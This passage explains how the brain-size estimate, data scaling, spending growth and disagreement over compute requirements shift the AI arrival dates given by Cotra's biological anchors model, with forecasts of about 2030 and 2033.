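The brain estimate matters more in Cotra's report than in AI Impacts' formula, because a larger network also needs more training data. According to a comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, the report assumed that data grows as the 0.8 power of network size. A brain estimate ten times higher therefore raises the computing needed for training by a factor of 10<sup>1.8</sup>, or about 63. The effect would be smaller in the full model, where some anchors grow only in proportion to the brain estimate.

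Faster growth in spending brings the forecast date only slightly closer, because the model limits spending. In the unchanged model, the largest run already costs about $400 billion by 2047, so faster growth mostly means reaching the limit sooner and then waiting for chips and algorithms to improve. Slower growth delays the date much more, which is why the superforecasters' dates were so late. Holding the budget fixed, as AI Impacts usually did, would have delayed the date by 11 years.

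The model also shows how much the dispute with Yudkowsky affects the forecast. The date moves 8 years earlier if machines need 1,000 times less computation than the biological anchors imply, and 11 years later if they need 1,000 times more. Errors of that size leave a forecast vague but still usable. If the true requirement could differ by ten or twenty orders of magnitude, as Yudkowsky thought possible, the anchors would be useless for forecasting.

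Together, the measured rates for algorithms, chips and spending give a date of about 2030, the same as Crox's average, but that date requires a single training run costing about $350 billion. If spending grows only as fast as Cotra assumed, the date is 2033 and the run costs less than $9 billion.
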